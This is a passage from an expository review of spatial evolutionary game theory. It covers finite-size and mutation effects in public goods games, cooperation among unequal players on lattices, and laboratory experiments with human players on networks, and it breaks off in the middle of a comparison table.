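Any of the three strategies can be the first to die out. In a well-mixed population their shares rise and fall in turn until random fluctuations eliminate two of them, and Hauert (2005) notes in *Volunteering in Public Goods games* that the survivors are usually loners. Szabó and Hauert (2002) ran a pairwise version in *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma games with optional participation*, using a random network of a million players with four neighbours each. At a temptation of 1.8, about 87 per cent of runs ended with only loners and 13 per cent with only defectors. Even a million players were too few to prevent extinction, because the whole network went through the cycle in step. On a square lattice distant areas are out of step, so a strategy that is scarce in one place is common in another.

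### Why defectors are scarce when cooperation barely pays

Just above F = 2, cooperators replace loners much more slowly than defectors replace cooperators or loners replace defectors. At F = 2.02, in an area without defectors, a loner that looks at a cooperator copies it with a probability of 31 per cent, while a cooperator that looks at a loner copies it with a probability of 23 per cent, so cooperators gain ground slowly. But a cooperator that looks at a lone defector beside it copies it almost every time, and a defector inside a group of defectors is almost as certain to copy a loner it looks at. Loners therefore replace defectors as fast as defectors spread through cooperators, which keeps the number of defectors low at any moment.

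Szabó and Hauert found that the defectors' share shrinks in proportion to F − 2, while the fluctuations in that share stay the same size. To keep chance from eliminating the defectors, the lattice must be large enough that their average number far exceeds its typical fluctuation. The average number grows as L² and the fluctuation as L, so the side length L must grow as 1/(F − 2). Protecting the defectors as well at F = 2.02 as at F = 2.2 would take a lattice ten times as wide. With two strategies near a directed percolation threshold, coming ten times closer to the threshold requires a lattice only about 5.4 times as wide.

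Szabó and Hauert found that near F = 2, cooperators and loners occupy almost equal shares of the lattice, and the rare defectors maintain that balance. If the defectors die out, the cooperators' small advantage over loners, 1.02 to 1, is enough for cooperators to fill the lattice.

### Smaller lattices and a one-in-a-million mutation

Shen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Mutation mitigates finite-size effects in spatial evolutionary games*, repeated the game on smaller lattices, with 100 runs of 100,000 steps for each setting. They used Szabó and Hauert's results on a 2,000 × 2,000 lattice as their benchmark. On a 200 × 200 lattice at F = 2.02, the defectors died out and cooperators took over, whereas all three strategies survive in the benchmark. At F = 4.6 the loners died out instead, leaving cooperators and defectors.

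Finite size therefore does not always favor defection. At F = 2.02, the scarce defectors died out by chance, leaving full cooperation instead of a lasting mixture. On a small lattice near the upper threshold of the weak dilemma, cooperators are scarce and die out by chance, leaving full defection.

At F = 2.02, the results stayed the same from 50 × 50 to 800 × 800 sites, a 256-fold increase in the number of players, and disagreed with the benchmark at every size. Researchers often test for finite-size effects by trying a few sizes and looking for a change, but that test would have missed the error here. At F = 4.6, however, the discrepancy disappeared at 800 × 800.

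Part of the gap at 2.02 may come from the starting pattern. Szabó and Hauert say that simulations close to F = 2 need careful preparation as well as a very large lattice. They suggest lowering F gradually to the desired value, or starting with neighbouring strips of defectors and loners in a lattice of cooperators. If Shen and colleagues started from random mixtures, as is usual, their simulations differed from the benchmark in both lattice size and starting pattern.

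They fixed this by adding mutation. With probability μ, a player due to update switches to one of the other strategies at random instead of comparing payoffs. At μ = 10^−6, the 200 × 200 lattice matched the benchmark at both values of F. If a step gives every player one chance to update on average, this rate produces one mutant about every 25 steps. On an all-C lattice, half the mutants are defectors and almost all of those spread, so full cooperation lasts about 50 steps instead of forever. Mutation also brings back loners.

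Too little mutation leaves extinct strategies absent for too long, and too much mutation distorts the mixture. The rates that reproduced the benchmark were approximately:

| Lattice | F = 2.02 | F = 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 × 50 | 10^−5 to 10^−3 | 5 × 10^−6 to 10^−5 |
| 200 × 200 | 10^−7 to 10^−4 | 10^−7 to 10^−5 |

Shen and colleagues conclude that the window of mutation rates widens as the lattice grows, and they expect it to stop changing beyond a certain size. But the lower end should keep falling, because a lattice large enough to keep all its strategies needs no mutation. At F = 2.02, the upper end is ten times higher on the small lattice than on the large one. Rates between 10^−4 and 10^−3 distort the mixture on 200 × 200 sites, so the agreement on 50 × 50 sites at these rates probably results from two errors cancelling out.

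The evidence at F = 4.6 is weaker than at 2.02. Szabó and Hauert measured the loners' threshold as 4.6005 ± 0.0005, so 4.6 lies within the error of the threshold itself. Loners die out there by directed percolation, for which a standard scaling relation implies that a steady supply of mutants at rate μ holds the rare strategy at a share of about μ^0.27 at the threshold. A thousandfold reduction in the mutation rate thus lowers the loners' share only about sixfold. Close to the threshold, mutants alone can keep the loners near the benchmark level, and some mutation rate will match that level whether or not the lattice would otherwise sustain them. On 50 × 50 sites the window of suitable mutation rates spans only a factor of two, so finding it requires knowing the correct result in advance. Shen and colleagues also report that 10^−6 works on this lattice, although it lies outside the window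 they give.

They recommend varying both the mutation rate and the lattice size, and trusting results that hold across a range of both. This is a stronger test than varying size alone, since it would have shown that the all-C result at F = 2.02 was false.

### Letting prepared mixtures compete

An older remedy gives each possible mixture time to form before it competes. *Competition of tolerant strategies in the spatial public goods game* (Szolnoki and Perc, 2016) used it for a game with eight strategies: cooperators, defectors, loners and five kinds of tolerant player, M0 to M4. An M2 player, for example, contributes when its group has fewer than two defectors and otherwise acts as a loner. All tolerant players pay a cost γ for checking on their group.

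Szolnoki and Perc call a set of strategies that can persist on its own a subsystem solution. One consists of defectors, cooperators and loners, and another of defectors, cooperators and the tolerant players M1 and M2. To find out which displaces the other, they divided a 2,400 × 2,400 lattice into two halves and filled each at random with the strategies of one solution. They kept the border between the halves closed for 20,000 steps, while each half settled into its own pattern, and then opened it. With γ = 0.35, the mixture with loners took over at F = 2.80 and the mixture with tolerant players at F = 2.81.

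Each mixture persists on its own at both values of F, so simulating them separately would not have located the threshold. Perc (2017), in *Stability of subsystem solutions in agent-based models*, determines which mixture wins from the average direction in which the border between them moves. With several candidates, one lattice can hold a patch of each, arranged so that every pair shares a border.

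Perc and colleagues explain that a random start gives all strategies equal space but not an equal chance. Some strategies survive only in combination with others, and some combinations take much longer to form. On a small lattice, the combinations that form quickly eliminate a strategy that the slower ones need. On a large lattice, every combination can form somewhere, and the strongest then spreads.

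At γ = 0.35 and somewhat higher F, the tolerance game has a phase that appears only on small lattices. Most strategies die out early, leaving defectors, M2, M1 and ordinary cooperators. On small lattices, M1 nearly always dies out next, and the run ends with a mixture of defectors and M2. On large lattices, the ordinary cooperators die out first. M1 and M2 then eliminate the defectors, and everyone left contributes. For some payoffs, Szolnoki and Perc never saw this defector-free outcome at 500 × 500 sites and always saw it at 6,000 × 6,000.

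A simulation on a lattice of only 200 × 200 sites, at F = 2.97, confirmed which solution is stronger. After 1,000 steps from a random start, only defectors and M2 remained. Small patches of cooperators, loners and M1 were then inserted. The loners and cooperators died out again, but M1 spread together with M2, and within 1,300 steps no defectors were left. The small lattice could therefore sustain the defector-free state, but could not reach it from a random start without the added patches.

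Szolnoki and Perc argue from this that nobody should dismiss such a solution for needing an unrealistically large population. They are right about its stability, but a real population of 40,000 players that began as a random mixture would probably still end up with defectors unless someone reintroduced M1.

Small size can thus help defectors or harm them, depending on which combinations form quickly. Two punishment games make the same contrast:

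- **Defectors lost by chance.** Perc and colleagues show a game with defectors, cooperators and pool punishers, who contribute and also pay into a fund that fines defectors. On a 390 × 390 lattice at F = 2, a random start ended with pool punishers only. A prepared start led to the correct result, in which all three strategies coexist.
- **Cooperators nearly lost by chance.** In *Second-order freeriding on antisocial punishment restores the effectiveness of prosocial punishment* (Szolnoki and Perc, 2017), some cooperators punish defectors and some defectors punish cooperators. At F = 3 on an 800 × 800 lattice, a single small cluster of punishing cooperators survived the early stages, and it grew to fill the lattice within 6,000 steps. On a smaller lattice, an early accident would probably have left only defectors.

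### Where mutation falls short

Shen and colleagues also tried mutation on the eight-strategy game. At μ = 10^−6, results on a 200 × 200 lattice came close to those on a 2,400 × 2,400 lattice but did not match them. On a 50 × 50 lattice, no intermediate mutation rate worked. They expect a larger lattice and a different rate to remove the difference, but did not run those simulations.

Mutation introduces one player at a time, which is not always enough. Perc and colleagues point out that in the pool punishment game at low F, the offspring of a single defector can take over a lattice of cooperators or pool punishers, but only a large enough compact cluster of cooperators or punishers can defeat defectors. Rare mutation is therefore a good remedy when small size wrongly removes the defectors, but the error may remain for a very long time when small size wrongly removes the cooperators.

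In the optional game with three strategies, each strategy can return from a single mutant because the strategies beat one another in a cycle. A single loner can spread among defectors, since it earns 1 and they earn 0. A single cooperator among loners earns the same 1 as they do, so it can gain a cooperating partner by chance, and the pair then earns slightly more than the loners. In the eight-strategy game, by contrast, a lost mixture may need several strategies to return near one another.

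*Context-sensitive norm enforcement reduces sanctioning costs in spatial public goods games* (2025) reports that simulations with a mutation rate of 10^−6 gave exactly the same shares and thresholds as simulations without mutation that started from random states. The lattice had 1,200 × 1,200 sites, a size at which the paper regards finite-size effects as negligible. The agreement shows that such a low mutation rate barely distorts the results, but not that it corrects finite-size errors on small lattices.

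### What winning means when no state is final

With mutation, no state is absorbing, and the population can eventually get from any composition to any other. Its changes over time then form an ergodic Markov chain, meaning that in the long run the population spends a fixed share of its time in each composition, wherever it started. No strategy takes over permanently, so researchers measure how common each one is on average.

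Adding mutation changes which results researchers report. *Evolutionary dynamics of collective-risk social dilemma game with risk uncertainty* (2026) compares three kinds of player in a population of 60. Without mutation, it reports each kind's fixation probability and compares it with the neutral value of one third. With mutation, it reports the average level of cooperation and how often groups reach their goal. For two strategies, *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* (2026) counts cooperation as favoured when cooperators average more than half of the population.

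An average above one half is informative only if mutation is not too frequent, because very frequent mutation pushes the frequency of both strategies towards one half whatever the payoffs. *Evolution of cooperation in multiplex interaction networks* (2026) finds that in finite populations the average level of cooperation can fall, rise, or fall and then recover as mutation increases. Where it only rises, selection opposes cooperation at every mutation rate, and the extra cooperators are mutants. *How mutation affects evolutionary games on graphs* (2012) shows with exact calculations that frequent mutation also breaks up clusters on a lattice.

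The long-run average does not automatically equal the result on a large lattice either. Take the optional game at F = 2.02 on a lattice small enough to become uniform between mutations. A mutant defector almost always takes over all-C, and a mutant loner almost always takes over all-D. A mutant cooperator takes over all-L only about one time in five, by a rough calculation from the copying probabilities, because its advantage is so small. The lattice therefore stays in all-L about five times as long as in either of the other states, which makes about 70 per cent of the time. The same game thus has three answers:

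- With no mutation, runs on a small lattice end in all-C.
- With extremely rare mutation and unlimited time, a small lattice is mostly loners.
- On a very large lattice, cooperators and loners hold nearly equal shares and a few defectors persist.

Simulations at the lowest rates do not reach the second answer, because mutations are too rare. At μ = 10^−10, a 200 × 200 lattice has on average 0.4 mutations in 100,000 steps, so most runs contain none and repeat the result without mutation. In Shen and colleagues' window, between these extremes, mutants arrive often enough to prevent a uniform state from lasting but too seldom to alter the local patterns.

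Szolnoki and Perc left mutation out for a different reason. Permanent mutation keeps every strategy present, so there are no sharp transitions between phases with different sets of survivors, and a phase diagram loses its meaning. Shen and colleagues accept this drawback because they want to study games with so many strategies that nobody can prepare and compare every possible mixture. They mention a public goods game with 24 strategies, which researchers have examined only in well-mixed populations.

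The kind of mutation matters as well as its rate. García and Traulsen (2012), in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, show that when mutations are rare, strategy A is more common than B in the long run if

μ(B→A)·ρ_A > μ(A→B)·ρ_B,

where ρ is each strategy's fixation probability and μ the rate of mutation from one to the other. Any finite disadvantage in the game can thus vanish if mutation runs mainly in one direction. They also studied the optional game with punishers in a well-mixed population. When all mutations were equally likely, cooperators who punish were the most common strategy under strong selection. When loners mutated less often than the others, loners could become the most common instead. Shen and colleagues let every strategy mutate to every other with equal probability. Inside their window this choice should matter little, but on lattices that spend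 most of their time in uniform states it helps determine which strategy is most common.

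## Unequal players on the same grid: what uniformity costs cooperators

On the square lattices discussed so far, every player has the same number of neighbours, plays for the same stakes and passes on its strategy as easily as anyone else. Some researchers have kept the grid but made the players unequal, which shows how much this equality harms cooperators.

### A fixed status for every player

In *Social diversity and promotion of cooperation in the spatial prisoner's dilemma game*, Perc and Szolnoki (2007) used the weak dilemma with four neighbours and no self-play on a 300 × 300 torus. All players revised their strategies simultaneously by pairwise comparison at K = 0.1. Each player drew a random factor before the run and kept it throughout. In each game, both partners multiplied their payoffs by the smaller of their two factors, which kept every game a weak prisoner's dilemma.

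The factors averaged 1 and came from three distributions. The table shows the results for the widest spread that Perc and Szolnoki allowed. The two middle columns follow from their formulas. The stake of a game is the smaller of the two players' factors.

| Distribution of the factors | Median factor | Average stake | Temptation at which cooperators die out |
|---|---|---|---|
| all equal | 1 | 1 | 1.01 |
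| uniform, from 0 to 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 1.20 |
| exponential | 0.69 | 0.50 | 1.28 |
| power law | 0.41 | 0.33 | 1.34 |

In the power-law case, one player in a hundred has a factor above 9. Unequal players also eliminated the defectors over a wide range of temptations, which equal players never did.

Part of the gain could come from smaller payoffs, which have the same effect as more noise at a fixed K. The power-law case corresponds to K of about 0.3 on a lattice of equal players, close to the best noise level for cooperators. Even there, equal players who revise one at a time withstand a temptation of only about 1.08 (Szabó and Szolnoki, 2008, *Cooperation in spatial Prisoner's Dilemma with two types of players*), so most of the rise to 1.34 must come from the inequality itself.

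### The feedback of influence

Suppose a defector is so influential that its four cooperating neighbours copy it one after another. At b = 1.2, its payoff falls from 4.8 to 0. An influential cooperator among four defectors starts at 0 and gains 1 each time a neighbour copies it, until it earns 4. When the two are then compared, the cooperator has the higher payoff, so its strategy spreads.

When players are equal, a defector also loses victims as its neighbours copy it. But its neighbours are as influential as it is, and cooperators from further out soon retake some of the sites, which gives the defector new victims. Followers with little influence are more likely to keep their leader's strategy. In the power-law case, a player with the median factor and four cooperating neighbours earns 1.17 on average, while a player with a factor of 9 earns 3.6, so others seldom copy the median player.

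Perc and Szolnoki tested this explanation by giving nearby players similar factors. As they increased the distance over which factors were similar, the temptation at which cooperators died out fell almost linearly, until it was only slightly higher than for equal players. An influential defector now had influential neighbours, who did not automatically copy it.

Szolnoki and Szabó (2007), in *Cooperation enhanced by inhomogeneous activity of teaching for evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma games*, separated influence from payoffs. All their players earned ordinary payoffs, but neighbours copied half of them, chosen at random, at only a tenth of the usual rate. They compared this with three other arrangements on the square lattice at K = 1:

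- If half of the players were slow to copy others, instead of others being slow to copy them, cooperation hardly changed.
- If copying was slow in both directions along randomly chosen links, cooperation hardly changed either.
- If influential and ordinary players alternated like the colours of a chessboard, cooperation rose at low temptations and fell at high ones.

Cooperators gained a lot only when influential and ordinary players were mixed at random. On the chessboard, no influential player has an influential neighbour, and Szabó and Szolnoki note that the feedback helps cooperators only if influential players can copy one another. Cooperators therefore do best when influential players have mostly ordinary neighbours and a few influential ones.

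The proportion of influential players that is best for cooperators depends on the size of the neighbourhood. With 24 neighbours and b = 1.05, cooperators die out when all players are equally influential, but Szabó and Szolnoki found that they survived if the proportion of influential players was within a certain range. Cooperators did best when about a fifth of the players were influential, compared with about half for four neighbours. The difference in influence also had to be large. If neighbours copied ordinary players at no less than half the rate of influential ones, cooperators died out whatever the proportion.

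The gain from unequal influence disappears as K goes to zero but persists when K becomes very large. At very large K, the temptation at which cooperators die out falls to 1 when players are equal, but Szolnoki and Szabó found that it stayed above 1 when influence was unequal.

### Unequal payoffs under weak selection

Differences in payoff alone don't have this lasting effect. McAvoy and Hauert (2015), in *Asymmetric evolutionary games*, let payoffs depend on the two players' sites. They showed that on a large network where everyone has k neighbours, strategies under weak selection evolve as if everyone played the average game. In the donation game under death-birth updating, cooperators are favoured if the average benefit is more than k times the average cost, however unequal the sites.

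Their result also covers pairwise comparison, so it applies to Perc and Szolnoki's payoffs. The average game is the weak dilemma with every payoff multiplied by the average stake, and this scaling does not change which strategy is favoured. Under weak selection, local competition still cancels the benefit of help when payoffs are unequal. The gains in the table above therefore require payoffs large enough to affect copying strongly.

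Inequality can still change how often cooperators take over, even if it does not change the threshold. *Predicting success of cooperators across arbitrary heterogeneous environmental landscapes* (Kargaran, Kaveh and Chatterjee, 2026) models a 10 × 10 torus on which half the sites are rich and half are poor. Cooperators on rich sites give larger benefits at the same cost. When cooperators on poor sites gave no benefit, a lone cooperator's fixation probability was about 4 per cent higher than on a uniform lattice if the rich sites formed one block, and about 5 per cent lower if rich and poor sites alternated. At a benefit-to-cost ratio near 4, neither arrangement made a noticeable difference.

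Grouping similar sites together helps cooperators here but harms them in Perc and Szolnoki's model. Cooperators in a block of rich sites exchange large benefits, but on the chessboard they give large benefits to neighbours who can give nothing back. Rich sites here increase how much a player gives, not how strongly it influences others.

### Wealth that cooperators build up

In Lee, Jeong and Lee (2026), *Discontinuous Wealth-Gradient Transition Driving Cooperation*, players start out equal and become unequal by playing. They add their payoffs from the donation game to their wealth, and the poorer partner's wealth sets the stake of each game. The benefit is 1, the cost is r, and strategies update by a death-birth rule.

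Most of their analysis concerns a line of players with two neighbours each. Take first the case without wealth. When the cooperator at the border is due for replacement, the cooperator behind it, which has cooperators on both sides, earns 2(1 − r), and the defector in front earns 1. When the defector at the border is due, the cooperator next to it earns 1 − 2r and the defector behind it earns nothing. Cooperators have the higher payoff in both contests, and so tend to advance, if r is below 1/2. Wealth changes this because a poor defector can win little even from a rich cooperator. If each cooperator near the border is g times as wealthy as the next player towards the defectors, cooperators advance when

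g > 1/(2(1 − r)).

At r = 0.68, g must exceed 1.56. It starts at 1, so the defectors advance at first. With the settings that Lee and colleagues mostly used, a cooperator among cooperators becomes 2.56 per cent richer at every step. The ratio of wealth between two players therefore grows by 2.56 per cent for each step that the border stays between them, and reaches 1.56 after about 18 steps.

At equal wealth, the border moves one site in about 5.6 steps, which leaves a wealth ratio of 1.15. At that ratio, the defectors need about 8 steps per site, which raises the ratio to 1.23, and then about 10 steps per site. The border keeps slowing until it almost stops, the ratio passes 1.56, and the cooperators win back the line. At r = 0.8, however, the border takes fewer than four steps per site. The ratio settles at about 1.06, far below the 2.5 that cooperators would need, and the line ends in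 all-D.

The outcome changes at r = 0.695, well above the threshold of 0.5 for players without wealth. In Lee and colleagues' equation, the wealth ratio at the border jumps at that point from about 1.28 to about 1.64. No value in between is stable, because a slower border raises the ratio and a higher ratio slows the border. Simulations with 4,000 players agreed closely with the calculation.

Noise helps the cooperators on the line. Without noise the critical cost is only about 0.53. With more noise, the border moves back and forth and spends longer at each site, so the wealth ratio has more time to grow. Larger populations also help, because a short line can become all-D before the ratio has grown enough.

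On a 64 × 64 lattice with four neighbours, cooperators with wealth recovered from an initial decline at r = 0.45, although the critical cost without wealth is 0.25 when selection is weak. But noise on this lattice also breaks clusters of cooperators into pieces that die out before they become rich, so the critical cost is highest at an intermediate noise level. The benefit of wealth, compared with the same lattice without it, kept increasing with noise.

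In *How Wealth Accumulation Can Promote Cooperation*, Chadefaux and Helbing (2010) studied the version in which players copy their most successful neighbour without noise, on a torus of 10,000 players. Cooperators almost disappeared within a few steps, but the few who survived in the middle of clusters had become wealthy enough to take over nearly the whole lattice.

Cooperators were more likely to win on larger lattices, because one surviving cluster is enough and a larger lattice is more likely to contain one. These clusters spread, unlike the frozen 3 × 3 blocks of the deterministic game, so the average share of cooperators also rose with lattice size.

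### Differences that change in time

Kim, Son and Park (2026), in *Effects of spatial environmental noise on evolution of cooperation*, found that fixed differences between sites hardly matter. They studied the donation game on a line with empty sites, using a benefit of 1 and a cost of r. At each update, a randomly chosen player dies with probability

1/(1 + A exp(payoff)),

where A is the quality of its site. A neighbour's offspring then fills the empty site at a later update, and payoffs play no part in this. The offspring has the other strategy in 1 per cent of cases. Empty sites separate cooperators from defectors, and therefore protect them.

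When Kim and colleagues randomly redrew the quality of every site at each step, cooperators came to outnumber defectors under conditions that had favoured defectors. The whole population also died out under a wider range of conditions. When each site kept its random quality, the boundary between conditions that favoured cooperators and those that favoured defectors barely moved.

The changing noise works by raising death rates, because a bad draw raises the chance of dying by more than an equally good draw lowers it. With an average quality of 0.9, a standard deviation of 0.5 and r = 0.6, the paper's approximation gives a rise from 29.0 to 33.5 per cent in the death probability of a defector with one cooperating neighbour. The probability for a cooperator with one cooperating and one defecting neighbour rises less, from 57.6 to 60.8 per cent.

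Kim and colleagues attribute the weak effect of fixed differences to quality varying too finely from site to site for large good or bad regions to form. That can't be the whole reason, because the changing noise is just as fine-grained and has a strong effect. When quality is fixed, survivors probably also accumulate on the good sites, which would offset the higher average death rate. Fixed differences did affect single runs. Some sites were so bad that nobody could live there, and the share of cooperators varied widely between runs, although its average hardly changed.

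These results don't contradict those of Perc and Szolnoki, because the two models make players unequal in different ways. A site with a high death rate changes its occupant often, which is more like copying others quickly than like being influential. Szolnoki and Szabó found that differences in how quickly players copy have almost no effect. The resemblance is imperfect, since a player that lives longer has more chances to fill a neighbouring site. An influential player on a line also has only two neighbours to win over.

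They also do not contradict the results on wealth, although Lee and colleagues also studied a line. Wealth depends on a player's past strategy, so the rich players are cooperators, whereas site quality in Kim and colleagues' model is independent of strategy. The two models also differ in their noise. In Lee and colleagues' model, noise is randomness in who fills a site, which gives wealth time to build up at the border. In Kim and colleagues' model, it is randomness in the environment, which raises death rates.

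### Which uniform lattice to compare with

Cooperators on the square lattice with four neighbours do worse when all players are equal, but this lattice is already unfavourable to them. On the kagome lattice, where players are also equal and have four neighbours, cooperators survive at temptations up to 3/2 as noise goes to zero, compared with 1.34 for the most unequal players on the square lattice at K = 0.1. Szolnoki and Szabó found that unequal influence also helps cooperators on the kagome lattice once there is noise, so both lattice shape and inequality between players matter.

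Whether inequality seems to help cooperation can depend on which uniform population it is compared with. In *Heterogeneous contributions can jeopardize cooperation in the Public Goods Game* (Flores, Vainstein and colleagues, 2023), cooperators on a 100 × 100 torus contributed 0.5, 1 or 2 to a common pool, and players copied the contribution along with the strategy. When all cooperators contributed the same amount, they needed a synergy factor of about 4.3 to survive if they contributed 0.5, 4.58 if they contributed 1, and 4.8 if they contributed 2. The threshold rose because a larger contribution has the same effect as less noise. Where these types coexisted, a mixed population had more cooperators than one in which all contributed 2, but fewer than one in which all contributed 0.5. Large contributors exploited small ones and survived at synergy factors too low for them to survive alone.

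More inequality does not always help cooperators more. Perc (2011), in *Does strong heterogeneity promote cooperation by group interactions?*, gave players unequal shares of the common pool. Drawing the factors that set these shares from a uniform distribution lowered the synergy factor cooperators needed on the square lattice from 3.74 to 2.45. Exponentially distributed factors lowered it about as much, but cooperators then occupied less of the lattice and eliminated the defectors under fewer conditions. In Perc and Szolnoki's two-player game, the exponential distribution had worked better than the uniform one.

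Fixed differences between players also make the thresholds harder to measure. By a standard criterion in statistical physics, such differences change the behaviour of a transition if the correlation-length exponent times the number of dimensions is less than 2. For directed percolation on a square lattice the product is 1.47, which meets this condition. Perc warns that a losing strategy can survive for a very long time in patches where the random factors happen to favour it, and longer in larger patches. Short runs are therefore even more misleading than on a lattice of equal players.

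## People, learning programs and language models on a lattice

In nearly all the models so far, players copy neighbours who earn more. To test whether real players do this, researchers have put people on virtual lattices, and more recently learning programs and language models. The lattices with human players are small because experimenters have to pay the players and keep them all at their screens at once.

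### Sixteen students on a torus

Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010), in *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, divided 400 biology students into 25 groups of 16 and placed each group on a 4 × 4 torus. In each of 25 rounds, a student chose to cooperate with all four neighbours or defect against all four. Two cooperators earned 30 cents each and two defectors 10 cents each. A defector earned 40 cents from a cooperator, who got nothing. These payoffs make it a donation game with a benefit of 30 cents and a cost of 10, plus 10 cents per game for each player. After each round, the students saw what their neighbours had chosen and earned.

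In 15 groups, players kept the same neighbours throughout. In the other ten, the computer reshuffled all positions every round, so no cluster could last. Cooperation started at 70.0 per cent with fixed neighbours and 70.6 per cent with reshuffled ones, and it declined in both. After a correction for the number of rounds compared, cooperation did not differ significantly between the two conditions in any round.

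Copying the most successful neighbour explained 62 per cent of choices at the start. The unexplained share fell by about 4 per cent per round, from 38 per cent to about 16 per cent near the end. A random choice matches this rule half the time, so Traulsen and colleagues estimated the share of random choices as twice the unexplained share, or about three quarters at first and three in ten near the end.

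Some players had nobody to copy, because all four neighbours had made the same choice as them. Defectors in this position switched to cooperation 25 per cent of the time, and cooperators switched to defection 28 per cent of the time. The second figure comes from only 45 cases, against 1,400 for the first, because cooperators rarely had four cooperating neighbours. If a cooperator and its four neighbours each defect with a probability of 28 per cent, all five cooperate again in the next round only 19 per cent of the time. A cluster breaks up before its higher earnings can attract imitators. When Traulsen and colleagues simulated players who chose at random as often as the students did, fixed and reshuffled neighbours gave almost the same results.

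However, random choices did not only harm cooperation. In *The Future of Social Experimenting* (2010), Helbing and Yu replied that the students cooperated more, and earned more, than pure copying would predict. They also calculated from Traulsen and colleagues' formula that cooperation could have spread after about 40 rounds, once random choices had become rare enough, but the experiment ended after 25. Frequent switching also means that a strategy that dies out by chance will not stay extinct, even among 16 players.

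### Nowak and May's game with 169 people

*Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* (Grujić, Fosco and colleagues, 2010) came closer to Nowak and May's model. It placed 169 students in Madrid on a 13 × 13 torus, where each played against eight neighbours but not against themselves. Two cooperators earned 7 cents each, a defector earned 10 cents from a cooperator, and all other payoffs were zero. These payoffs give a weak dilemma with a temptation of 10/7, or about 1.43.

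The same people played 47 rounds with fixed neighbours, 60 rounds with neighbours reshuffled every round, and 58 rounds with fixed neighbours in new positions. Cooperation began above 50 per cent, fell within about 25 rounds to a steady level near 20 per cent, and stayed there while neighbours were reshuffled. When neighbours were fixed again, cooperation started at 32 per cent and fell back.

Grujić and colleagues also simulated players who copied their best neighbour on the same lattice with the same payoffs. Depending on the initial conditions, the simulations ended with either no cooperators or almost only cooperators, and never near the level of cooperation in the experiment. More than 70 per cent of the students' choices matched the best neighbour's, but chance could explain this, because the match was about as good when Grujić and colleagues moved each student's recorded sequence of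 choices to a random site. In a questionnaire afterwards, nobody claimed to have copied the best neighbour.

The students' choices depended instead on how many neighbours had cooperated and on their own last choice. In the third part, a student who had just cooperated was more than 50 per cent likely to do so again if at least three of the eight neighbours had cooperated. A student who had just defected seldom cooperated next, and did so slightly less often the more neighbours had cooperated. Grujić and colleagues call this moody conditional cooperation. They classed 91 of the 169 students in the third part as moody conditional cooperators, 69 as always or mostly defecting, and nine as always or mostly cooperating.

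When neighbours changed every round, conditional cooperators who had just cooperated were less likely to cooperate again the more cooperation they had seen. Grujić and colleagues conclude that conditional cooperation is a form of reciprocity, which is pointless towards people one will probably not meet again.

### Why a network does not help players who ignore earnings

In the models, a cluster of cooperators spreads because outsiders see its high earnings and copy its members. Moody conditional cooperators ignore earnings, so this route is closed. A short calculation shows what remains. Suppose that a player who has just cooperated does so again with probability p + qx, where x is the share of its neighbours who cooperated, and that a player who has just defected cooperates with probability r − sx. If a share c of all players cooperate now, the expected share in the next round is

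c(p + qc) + (1 − c)(r − sc) + a(q + s)c(1 − c).

Here a is the assortment, the share of cooperators among a cooperator's neighbours minus their share among a defector's neighbours. The first two terms do not depend on the network. Clusters contribute only through the last term, which is small when a is small. For example, with c = 0.3, a = 0.1 and q + s = 0.5, this term adds one percentage point per round.

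Simulations in *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) are consistent with this. With a mixture of cooperators, defectors and moody conditional cooperators, the level of cooperation was the same on very different networks as in a well-mixed population. *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* (Grujić, Röhl and colleagues, 2012) reanalyzed the decisions of the 400 students on 4 × 4 lattices. The conclusion was that the way the students changed strategy does not promote cooperation in networks.

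In *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012), Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues tested the prediction on 1,229 pupils aged 17 and 18 from 42 Spanish schools. They placed 625 of them on a 25 × 25 torus with four neighbours each, and the other 604 on a network where each had between 2 and 16 neighbours. The payoffs were again 7, 10 and 0. The pupils played 51 rounds with fixed neighbours and then 59 with reshuffled ones.

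Cooperation fell quickly from about 60 to about 40 per cent and then slowly to about 30 per cent, along nearly identical curves on the two networks. Simulations in which players copy others had predicted high cooperation, especially on the irregular network. The pupils could see how much each neighbour had earned, but differences in earnings did not predict the pupils' next choices. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues suspect the slow decline came from conditional cooperators who gave up and became defectors.

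### Rings on which cooperation held

Two years later, *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation* (Rand, Nowak and colleagues, 2014) reported the opposite result. The researchers thought earlier experiments had failed because the benefit of cooperating was too small to satisfy the weak-selection rule b/c > k, where k is the number of neighbours. They used rings instead of square lattices and linked each player to the nearest one, two or three players on each side.

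In a laboratory experiment at Yale, 109 students played 50 rounds in groups of about eight, with two neighbours each and a benefit six times the cost. Cooperation stayed high, with no significant trend, when neighbours were fixed. It declined when neighbours were reshuffled, and in the second half it was significantly lower than with fixed neighbours (p = 0.039).

Rand and colleagues had 1,163 people play 15 rounds online in groups of about 24. They tried every combination of two, four or six neighbours (k) with a benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) of two, four or six. In the second half of the game, cooperation held steady where b/c exceeded k and kept falling where it did not. In the last round, cooperation was higher where b/c exceeded k than where the two were equal (p = 0.034), but it did not differ significantly between groups with b/c equal to k and groups with b/c below k. Reshuffling the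 neighbours made cooperation decline even when b/c exceeded k.

Clusters formed only on the fixed rings where b/c exceeded k, and there defectors did not earn significantly more than cooperators. Players on those rings also made fewer random changes that could break clusters up. Cooperators with only cooperating neighbours defected 5.1 per cent of the time when b/c exceeded k, and 14.1 per cent otherwise. At the lower rate, five neighbouring cooperators would all cooperate again in the next round 77 per cent of the time. The high rate among Traulsen and colleagues' students may therefore have been a response to a game that gave them little reason to cooperate.

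### Weighing the experiments

In small groups, the critical ratio from weak-selection theory is well above k. The table compares it with the ratio in each experiment. The payoffs 7, 10 and 0 have no single cost and benefit, so for them the table uses the equivalent ratio of 5.67 that Rand and colleagues calculated.

| Experiment, fixed neighbours | Players per group | Neighbours | b/c | Critical b/c at this size | Cooperation |
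|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traulsen and colleagues | 16 | 4 | 3 | 7 | declined from 70% |
| Grujić and colleagues | 169 | 8 | 5.67 | 8.7 | fell from over 50% to about 20% |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, lattice | 625 | 4 | 5.67 | 4.04 | fell from about 60% to about 30% |
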